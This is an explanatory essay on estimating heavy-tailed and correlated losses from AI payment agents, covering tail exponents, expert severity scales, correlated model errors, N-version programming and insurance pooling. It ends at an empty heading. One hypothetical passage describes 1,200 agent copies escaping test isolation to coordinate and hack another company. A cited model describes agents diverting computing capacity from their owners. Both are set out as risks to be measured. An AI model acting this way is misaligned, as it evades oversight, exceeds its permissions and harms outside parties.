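The MIT AI Incident Tracker is one of the larger collections. The version used in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) covers 1,498 incidents and rates many kinds of harm on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper treats these ratings only as a ranking, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analyzed autonomous-vehicle incidents and found that 96% were rated negligible or minor and only three counted as substantial, which is far too few to estimate a tail exponent.

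Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, combined public incident databases with lawsuits, company disclosures and usage figures. They judged the data too noisy and the period too short to draw strong conclusions about the rate of incidents per use. On severity, they forecast rather than measure, writing that the loss distribution for AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about extreme risks.

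Researchers can also grade the severity of errors in a test. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. AI judges scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. For 17 of the models, errors became less frequent with severity more slowly than an exponential curve would predict, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21. Because scores stop at 4, such a test can't show whether financial losses have an infinite average. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its AI judges agreed with one another only moderately, although three human raters ranked the models in much the same order.

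Wang fitted a curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many severe errors the model would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was too low for 17. Hard questions made errors of every severity more common. A firm that fits a curve to its agent's mistakes on routine invoices could similarly underestimate the large losses from unusual ones.

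A firm without its own loss record could use one from a similar system. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes starting from the known distribution for a similar system without AI and adding a small probability of an extreme failure, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and the heavy-tailed distribution's exponent, and revise both as data come in.

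This is a sensible start, but the result can depend mostly on the experts' choices. Suppose the firm takes its clerks' past errors, which average $500, and assumes that 1 error in 1,000 comes from a Pareto tail starting at $10,000. With an exponent of 1.5, the tail adds about $30 to the average loss per error. With an exponent of 1.1, it adds $110, and with 0.9, the average is infinite.

Theory gives little help in choosing between these exponents. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows how small random changes near a critical threshold can make a system jump suddenly and produce heavy-tailed damage. But Perrier cautions that knowing how a system's parameters are distributed does not automatically reveal how catastrophic losses are distributed.

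### When the average does not exist

Economists have argued about infinite averages in work on climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that a standard cost-benefit analysis can fail because the expected value it requires does not exist. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman's argument is about how much an extra dollar is worth to people who may become very poor. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption, Y, follows a bell curve. In a common economic model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to e^(-ηY), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If the curve's spread is known, the average of e^(-ηY) is finite because the curve falls off faster than the exponential rises.

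But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. If they allow for the true spread being larger than their estimate, the bell curve becomes a Student t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of Y. The exponential now rises faster than the tail falls, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the average finite. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up almost all their present consumption to avoid a remote catastrophe.

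The payments firm faces a simpler version of this problem. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its exponent is below 1, its overall average loss is infinite, however moderate the losses are in the other 90% of cases. The firm's uncertainty about the exponent causes this, even if none of its past losses were extreme.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that this value must have some limit, which makes the expectation finite again. The same objection applies to losses in money. Nobody can lose more than everything there is, so any real loss distribution has a cap and a finite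 average.

This reply is correct, but it only helps if the firm knows the cap. For a loss that can't exceed a cap c, the average is the area under the risk curve up to c. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1 and an exponent of 0.8, this gives:

average = 1 + (c^0.2 − 1)/0.2 = 5 × c^0.2 − 4

Raising the cap from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the average from about 16 to about 75. With an exponent of 3, the same change barely affects the average.

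| Tail exponent | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 75 | 311 | Infinite |

The estimated average at an exponent of 0.8 therefore depends largely on the cap, and past losses give little evidence of where the cap is. Weitzman anticipated the reply that some limit makes the answer finite. He accepted this, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

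A modeler can set a cap by accident. In *Random Number Generators and Heavy-Tail Distributions*, Feitelson simulated a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, whose running average should keep growing. With one common random number generator, the average soon settled. The generator could produce only 32,768 different values, so the simulation could never include a very large loss. A firm that relied on this simulation would have accepted a cap set by its software. Feitelson recommends choosing the cutoff deliberately and notes that an uncapped model might generate a file larger than all the disks in the world.

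The right cap also depends on who bears the loss. If the firm fails once it loses $1.2 million, no single error can cost it more than that, and the average in the earlier example drops from $500 to about $336. Suppliers and creditors bear any loss above that amount. For data breaches, Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses grew faster than the organizations, roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3. A cap based on a firm's experience when it was small would therefore be too low after it had grown.

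### Scores from 1 to 5 compress the tail

Organizations without loss data often ask experts to rate severity on a short scale and then average the scores. This hides most of what makes a heavy tail important.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. Its 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks over the five years from late 2025, assigning probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. In financial terms, a substantial harm meant $1 million to $100 million, a severe one $100 million to $10 billion, and a catastrophic one more than $100 billion.

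Each step up the scale adds 1 to the score but multiplies the loss by about 100. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a severe loss of $1 billion, which scores 4. Another has an even chance of a substantial loss of $10 million, which scores 3, or a catastrophic loss of $100 billion, which scores 5. Both have an average score of 4, but the expected loss is $1 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second. Averaging the scores is close to averaging the logarithms of the losses, which gives very little weight to the largest ones. The top category also has no upper limit, so a loss of $100 trillion scores the same as one of $101 billion.

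The study's results show this compression. Three risks tied for the highest average score, at 3.49.

| Risk | Average score | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

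The intervals overlap, so the panel may not have regarded these risks as different. But if the differences are real, then at $100 billion per catastrophe, the gap of 4.9 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics amounts to about $5 billion in expected loss, even though their average scores are identical.

The experts also rated the same risks assuming that organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Average scores fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points. Someone who looked only at these scores would see a modest improvement and miss that the experts' estimated probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%.

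The study helpfully reports the probability of catastrophe next to the average score. Its summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads with the finding that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These probabilities are averages of personal judgments, and the paper warns that they are not calibrated frequencies. The scale covers deaths and damage to democracy as well as financial losses, so experts may have had different harms in mind.

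Coarser severity scales lose more information. When Wang collapsed his nine severity levels into five, the ranking of models by tail shape correlated at only 0.16 with the original ranking. An organization that must rely on expert ratings should ask the experts for the probability of a loss above a stated amount, such as $1 million, and keep that estimate separate from the average.

### Checks on a loss record

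A firm that has recorded its losses can start by dividing the largest loss by the total. Among 100 errors from the Pareto distribution in the example, the largest is typically about $4,000, or nearly a fifth of the year's total. With a thin-tailed exponential distribution and the same $500 average, the largest would be about 5% of the total. The difference is clearer among 10,000 errors, where the largest would still make up around 9% of the total in the Pareto case but only 0.1% in the exponential one.

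Although a large share is a strong warning, a firm should take little reassurance from a small one, because the loss that would dominate the total may not have happened yet. The firm should also not discard a loss as an outlier just because it is much larger than the rest. Cooke and colleagues describe how actuaries at the US National Flood Insurance Program gave the year of Hurricane Katrina a weight of 1% in their historical average so that it would not overwhelm earlier experience. In heavy-tailed data, that one year may contain more information about the true average than all the others combined.

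If the running average keeps rising, the firm can shuffle the losses into a random order several times and replot the average each time. Shuffling removes a real upward trend, but if the losses have a heavy tail, the plots still jump at each very large loss and differ a good deal from one another.

The firm can then plot a risk curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. It sorts its losses from largest to smallest and plots each against the share of losses at least that large. With 100 losses, the largest goes at 1% and the second largest at 2%. A power law appears as a straight line that falls with a slope of a, while a thin tail gets steeper as losses grow. If losses ten times as large are less than ten times rarer, the exponent is below 1 and the average depends on the cap.

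A lognormal distribution can also look straight on the plot over a limited range, so a straight line doesn't prove that the losses follow a power law. Fitting the line by ordinary least squares can also give a badly wrong exponent, because the last few points vary the most and have the most influence on the fit. For k losses above a threshold u, a better estimate of the exponent a is k divided by the sum of ln(loss/u), with a standard error of about a/√k.

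With 100 errors and a true exponent of 1.1, the standard error is 0.11, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. After a year, the firm could not tell whether its uncapped average was finite. With 10,000 errors, the interval would narrow to about 1.08 to 1.12, which puts the average between roughly $420 and $630. This estimate is much better than averaging the losses directly, but it is valid only if the line stays straight beyond the largest loss on record. The firm should therefore calculate the average under several plausible caps and report the whole range, stating the cap next to each figure.

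## Testing whether errors happen together

A firm can fail without any single large loss if more than 2,400 payments of $500 go wrong in one year. An agent that averages 100 errors a year will practically never make that many if its errors are independent, but it might if they are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than independent errors would.

An AI agent's errors are especially likely to happen together because every payment passes through the same model, instructions and software. One fault can affect thousands of payments at once, and insurers fear that it could affect many firms that use the same model.

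### Clustered errors have the same average

Suppose the agent makes no isolated mistakes, but about once in 1,000 years a faulty update makes it misdirect 100,000 payments. That is still an average of 100 errors and $50,000 a year. But a single faulty update costs $50 million, more than 40 times the largest loss the firm can survive.

Each payment still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, because the update comes in 1 year in 1,000 and affects a tenth of the payments. When the total loss is the sum of the losses on individual payments, the expected total is the sum of their expected losses, even if the errors are linked. Because of this rule, called the linearity of expectation, the firm can't tell from even a perfectly accurate expected loss whether errors cluster.

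Clustering does change how much the number of errors varies from year to year. If n payments each have probability p of being wrong, and r is the average correlation between the errors on any two payments, then:

variance of the number of errors = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The correlation r is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if payments always go wrong together. Without the bracket, the formula gives the variance for independent errors. The bracket adds the effect of correlation. Each payment pairs with n − 1 others, and each pairing adds r × p × (1 − p) to the variance. A million payments form so many pairs that even a tiny correlation has a large effect on the variance.

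| Average correlation | Standard deviation of yearly errors | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $5,000 |
| 0.00001 | 33 | $17,000 |
| 0.001 | 316 | $158,000 |
| 0.1 (the faulty update) | 3,160 | $1.58 million |

A correlation of 0.001 makes the spread about 32 times as wide. Yet the firm would find it hard to notice such a small correlation, because learning that one payment is wrong raises the chance that another is wrong only from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

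Even the standard deviation does not determine the risk of failure. One agent might make 1,100 errors in one year out of 11 and none in the others, while another makes about 90 isolated errors every year and, once in 1,000 years, 10,000 more. Both average 100 errors a year with a standard deviation of about 316, so the firm needs the risk curve to tell them apart. The first agent never costs the firm more than $550,000 in a year, but the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing it about $5 million.

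### Harm that grows faster than the number of errors

Some losses grow faster than the number of errors. The firm's accounts department could correct a few wrong payments within a day, but thousands at once might leave suppliers unpaid for weeks, and some would stop delivering.

Suppose this disruption costs the firm, in dollars, the square of the number of errors in the year. Then 100 errors cost an extra $10,000, and 1,000 errors cost an extra $1 million. The expected disruption cost equals the variance of the number of errors plus the square of its average, so it depends on the correlation between errors. Although the agent averages 100 errors a year in all three cases, the expected disruption cost is $10,100 a year for independent errors, about $110,000 at a correlation of 0.001, and $10 million for the faulty update.

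The effect reverses if harm grows more slowly than the number of errors. The firm's owners can lose at most $1.2 million, so the faulty update costs them an average of $1,200 a year, and suppliers and creditors bear the other $48,800. Owners who considered only their own average losses would prefer one enormous failure every 1,000 years to 100 isolated errors a year.

### Two checkers can miss the same errors

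Correlation also raises the expected loss when a firm relies on a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose the agent drafts 20,000 payments wrongly each year, and two AI checkers each miss 1% of them. A wrong payment goes out only if both checkers miss it. If each has probability p of missing an error, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

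If the checkers are independent, together they miss 0.01% of the errors, so two wrong payments go out each year and cost $1,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, together they miss about 0.6%, so about 121 wrong payments go out and cost around $60,000. A single checker would let 200 through, so the second one still helps, but it catches only 40% of the errors the first one misses, instead of 99%. A firm that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate its loss by a factor of 60.

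### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, a method in which several teams each write a program separately to the same specification. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few moderately reliable programs could make an extremely reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs developed separately do not fail independently. They began with the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programs that different teams might write, a share θ(x) would fail on input x, and this share measures the input's difficulty. The average of θ over the inputs that arrive in use is p, the failure rate of a randomly chosen program.

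Now pick two programs at random and give them the same input. Because the teams worked separately, the chance that both programs fail on input x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the fact that variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. Since a variance can't be negative, two randomly chosen programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

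Their illustration uses two coins. In one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and in another, each has a 60% chance. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't influence each other, but they land tails together more often because they share a condition.

The effect is larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose 1 wrong payment in 60 comes from an invoice so confusing that 60% of checkers would miss the error, and every checker catches all the other wrong payments. Each checker then misses 1% overall, but two checkers jointly miss 0.36/60, or 0.6%. That is the same figure as before, with a correlation of about 0.6, although neither checker copied the other.

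Adding more checkers has limits too. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the uneven difficulty they assumed across inputs, reaching that rate would take 17 programs. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely. For example, if 60% of systems misread an invoice, a majority vote among three gets it wrong about 65% of the time.

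The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one pump has failed, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. Littlewood also suggests that joint failures may make up a growing share of the total as components improve, because engineers remove isolated faults more easily than shared ones. He found little hard evidence on the question at the time.

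### An experiment with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed it. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which measured joint failures directly. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases, and they used a different set for each version so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

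Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases. The paper's test statistic implies that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

Separating the programmers geographically did not prevent their programs from failing together. One program from the University of Virginia and one from the University of California at Irvine failed together 325 times, although multiplying their failure rates predicts about two joint failures.

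The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its results. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

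The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Advocates of N-version programming criticized it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had originally concluded only that calculations that assume versions fail independently can overstate the benefit of using multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

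Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar view in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*. They found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on the size of the improvement. Assessing it in a particular system remained difficult because that requires measuring how often the system's versions fail together.

### When deliberate differences help

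Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same population of possible programs. A firm can instead require the systems to work in different ways, which engineers call forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, the same derivation gives:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

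For the payments firm, one checker might be a language model that reads the invoice, and the other an ordinary program that compares the bank account with a register of suppliers. The language model may misread a blurry scan, which the program doesn't use. The program fails when the register is out of date, which doesn't necessarily make the invoice harder to read. If each checker misses 1% of wrong payments but they never miss the same one, together they miss none. In practice, both will probably miss some of the same payments, for example if a criminal forges the invoice and also changes the register.

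The benefit depends on how the firm combines its checks. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate different methods for certain systems that work if any one component works, such as a pair of checkers that can each block a payment. For systems that need two of three components to be right, they found no simple rule based only on conditions people can verify in practice.

Superficial differences between two systems may do little to prevent them from failing together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. Using different information or solving the problem in a different way seems to matter more.

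### Shared errors in current AI models

Cost used to discourage firms from building several versions of a system. Language models can now write programs so cheaply that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of the same specification, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. A firm can also use a second model to check the first for very little money. How much this protects the firm depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

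In a large study of this question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

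Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but models from different companies may not be different systems. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures. This is roughly the pattern Littlewood had suggested for engineered components. The models in the study are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

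These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Both rates matter if the firm has two agents process each invoice and pays only when their answers match. If both agents are wrong on the same 0.6% of invoices and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the firm makes a wrong payment on 0.36% of invoices.

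Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. A firm that uses a similar model to measure its agent's error rate could therefore underestimate that rate.

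Shared training data can cause models to make errors together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes a theoretical case in which a rare group is missing from a dataset. Every model trained on that dataset may fail on members of the group, however accurate it is overall. Similarly, several payment agents trained on the same data could all fail on a rare invoice format. Retraining on the same data helps only if the errors came from random choices made during training. If they came from the data, the developer needs more data.

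### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Kim and colleagues compared the models with a baseline in which all wrong answers are equally attractive, but some real questions have a wrong answer that looks very convincing. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline an analyst chooses. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier study.

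They reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated each answer choice as a separate item so the method could account for tempting wrong answers. The correlations between models shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this analysis, much of the apparent similarity came from the same questions being easy or hard for different models.

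However, the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed correlated, because the method had classified the questions they all missed as difficult. As the researchers added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether the leaderboard models lack shared blind spots or are so alike that the method can't detect them.

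This objection is serious for anyone who claims that AI models are becoming too similar, but it is little reassurance to a firm that relies on two checkers. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, shared difficulty makes joint failures more common than p². The firm loses the same $500 whether both checkers failed because the invoice was hard or because they learned the same bad habit.

The cause matters more when the firm chooses a remedy. If the checkers share a blind spot, a sufficiently different model may catch the errors. If the invoice is hard for almost every model, the firm should probably send it to a person or call the supplier.

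### Combining forecasts from different models

A similar question arises when people average several models' forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cited as typical among human forecasters. The correlations changed little when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise".

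The high correlations are weaker evidence of shared thinking than they appear. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three models face the same outcome, so it is part of every model's error. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1, on questions where half the answers are yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The variance of each forecast would be 1/12 and the variance of the outcome 1/4, which gives a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12).

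The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove an error they all make in the same direction.

### Ten copies of one agent

A firm could also run several copies of the same agent and let them vote. The copies may give different answers because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, trade in a simulated market on the answers to questions that each had one right and one wrong option.

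The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.70. To express what this means for a group, the researchers used the following formula, where N is the number of agents:

effective number of independent agents = N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The bracket also appears in the variance formula for payments. With N at 10 and r at 0.70, the result is about 1.4. Adding copies barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.43 here. In the experiment, accuracy stayed roughly level from 5 copies to 40. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

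Using models from different developers reduced the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Instructing copies of one model to take different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model favor answers people prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. These comparisons are good evidence that preference optimization raises the correlation, but only on questions like those in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The researchers acknowledge that using this benchmark may inflate the correlations.

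### Predicting which models will fail together

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to tell from models' writing which ones would make a good pair, before putting them to work. They collected repeated responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. For each of the 703 possible pairs, they measured how well the two models' responses compress together, since texts that share many patterns take up less space together than unrelated texts. They also repeated the measurement with the characters shuffled, to correct for similarities due only to how often each character appears.

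They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks. Pairs whose writing had fewer patterns in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between difference in writing patterns and shared wrong answers was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, and it was negative on every benchmark. A score for shared wrong answers, where zero is the level expected by chance, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar.

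The relationship is consistent but weak. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank, so many pairs that write differently will still fail together. Part of Jo and colleagues' objection also still applies, because the baseline allows for tempting wrong answers but not for some questions being harder than others. The method could help a firm shortlist second checkers, but the firm would still need to test them on its own payments.

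### Agents that influence one another

In the studies of checkers and test questions, models fail together because they face the same hard cases or have similar training. Agents that can communicate may also fail together because one agent's behavior changes what the others do.

Suppose a developer runs a security test with 1,200 copies of an agent that are supposed to be isolated from one another. The copies find a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them join in breaking into another company's computers.

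If each of the 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of joining, the chance that two or more would join would be less than 1%. The developer could not tell from the number alone how much of the behavior came from communication and how much from the agents being copies facing the same task. Either way, a firm that tested one agent alone and multiplied the result by 1,200 could get the average right and still be unprepared for hundreds of agents acting together.

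### Measuring joint failures

The firm can test its two checkers by giving both the same set of deliberately wrong payments and counting how many get past both. If each checker misses 1% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, an average of 0.1 payments in a set of 1,000 would get past both, so the firm would most likely see none. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, it would expect to see about six. The test payments have to include realistic hard cases, because checkers that both catch every obvious mistake may still miss the same difficult ones.

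The firm can also look for clusters in the agent's own past errors. The agent makes about 2,740 payments a day, with an average of 0.27 errors. If errors are independent, the variance of the daily count should be close to its average. A correlation of 0.001 between errors in payments on the same day would make the variance nearly four times the average. The firm should also group errors by supplier, invoice format and software version, because a fault that affects one supplier over many months may not show up in the daily counts.

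A clean result is only weak reassurance, because an agent whose only fault is the update that comes once in 1,000 years would have no recorded errors in almost every year. The firm also needs to list what its payments have in common, such as the model, the supplier register and the connection to the bank, and for each, estimate how many payments would go wrong if it failed.

The firm can check some of these estimates on a test copy of the system, for example by loading an outdated supplier register and timing how long staff take to notice. At 2,740 payments a day, a fault that misdirected every payment would take the firm past its $1.2 million limit in about 21 hours. If staff would need longer than that to notice, the firm has to limit how many payments one fault can reach, for instance with a staged rollout that starts each update on a small share of payments.

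## What insurers can pool and what they decline to cover

The payments firm could try to insure itself against a ruinous year. If expected loss were all that mattered, an insurer could cover the firm for slightly more than $50,000 a year. Insurers estimate expected losses for a living and lose money when they get them wrong, so insurance is a practical test of when expected loss is enough.

### How pooling works

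Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 2% chance of losing $1 million in a year to a faulty payments agent, and otherwise lose nothing. The expected loss is $20,000 per firm, although no firm loses exactly that amount. An insurer covering all 1,000 expects 20 claims a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.4 claims, and the chance of more than 35 claims in a year is below 0.1%.

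Insurers call this pooling. With n independent policies, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is the standard deviation for one policy divided by √n. Here, the standard deviation is $140,000 for one policy, so for the average it is about $4,400 with 1,000 policies and $440 with 100,000.

| Policies | Expected loss per policy | Money needed per policy to pay all claims in 99.9% of years |
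|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | $21,400 |

A large insurer can therefore charge a little more than the expected loss, plus its expenses, and pay every claim in almost every year. For risks like these, multiplying probability by consequence gives nearly the right price.

The losses also have to be bounded. With a tail as heavy as the one Henderson and colleagues estimated for shared cyber events, a single claim could exceed the premiums from all the other policies. Insurers therefore limit how much each policy pays, and the customer bears any loss above that limit.

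### One failure across 1,000 policies

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and all fail together in 2% of years. Each firm's expected loss is still $20,000, but the insurer pays nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $1 billion in each of the other two.

To pay its claims in such a year, the insurer needs the whole $1 billion. Selling more policies doesn't help, because 2,000 policies would require $2 billion. The money has to come from premiums and from investors, who want a return for putting their money at risk. If that return is 8% a year, the premium that covers it and the expected claims is about $21,100 when failures are independent and $92,600 when they are shared.

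A much rarer shared failure can have the same effect. Suppose nine-tenths of the expected loss comes from independent failures, and the shared failure has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. An insurer that wants to pay all claims in 99.9% of years still needs $1 billion, because the shared failure is more likely than the 1 in 1,000 chance of falling short that it accepts.

### Spreading a loss over a whole population

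Governments may be able to ignore some risks that insurers cannot. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind (1970) argued that a government that spreads the risk of a public investment over enough people should judge the investment by its expected value alone.

Their argument depends on how the cost of bearing risk shrinks. People will usually pay something to avoid a gamble, beyond its expected loss. For a small gamble, this extra payment is roughly proportional to the variance. If n people share a loss equally, each person's variance is 1/n² of the total. Adding up the extra payments of all n people gives:

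total cost of bearing the risk ≈ ½ × A × V/n

V is the variance of the whole loss, and A measures how strongly each person dislikes risk. If a million people share the 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, the risk costs them about $390,000 in total, on top of the expected loss of $20 million. This assumes that each person spends $50,000 a year and has a relative risk aversion of 2, a value economists often use. If 100 million such people share the risk, it costs them about $3,900 in total, and each would lose only $10 if the failure happened.

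The Arrow-Lind result comes from dividing one risk among many people, not from pooling many risks, as Arrow and Lind stress in a passage that Gardner (1979) quotes in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*. It can therefore apply even to a single shared failure, where an insurer has no separate risks to pool.

In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees set out conditions that the theorem requires. The government must initially take all the benefits and pay all the costs, then pass on the net result through taxes. That result must be independent of what people would otherwise earn, and each person's share of it must shrink towards zero as the population grows.

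An AI failure could break any of these conditions. If the payments firm collapses, its suppliers bear the loss unless the government compensates them. If a failure cuts off electricity, each household goes without power no matter how many other households there are. And if it damages the whole economy, people have to pay their share just when their incomes have fallen.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a loss of this last kind. In the model, AI agents divert computing capacity from the work their owners want. The more they divert in total, the more likely it is that a common loss destroys part of the economy's output. Workers and owners all lose the same fraction of their income, so a larger population doesn't make anyone's loss smaller. The model illustrates how the conditions can fail, but it is not evidence that such a loss is likely.

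### What insurers have excluded

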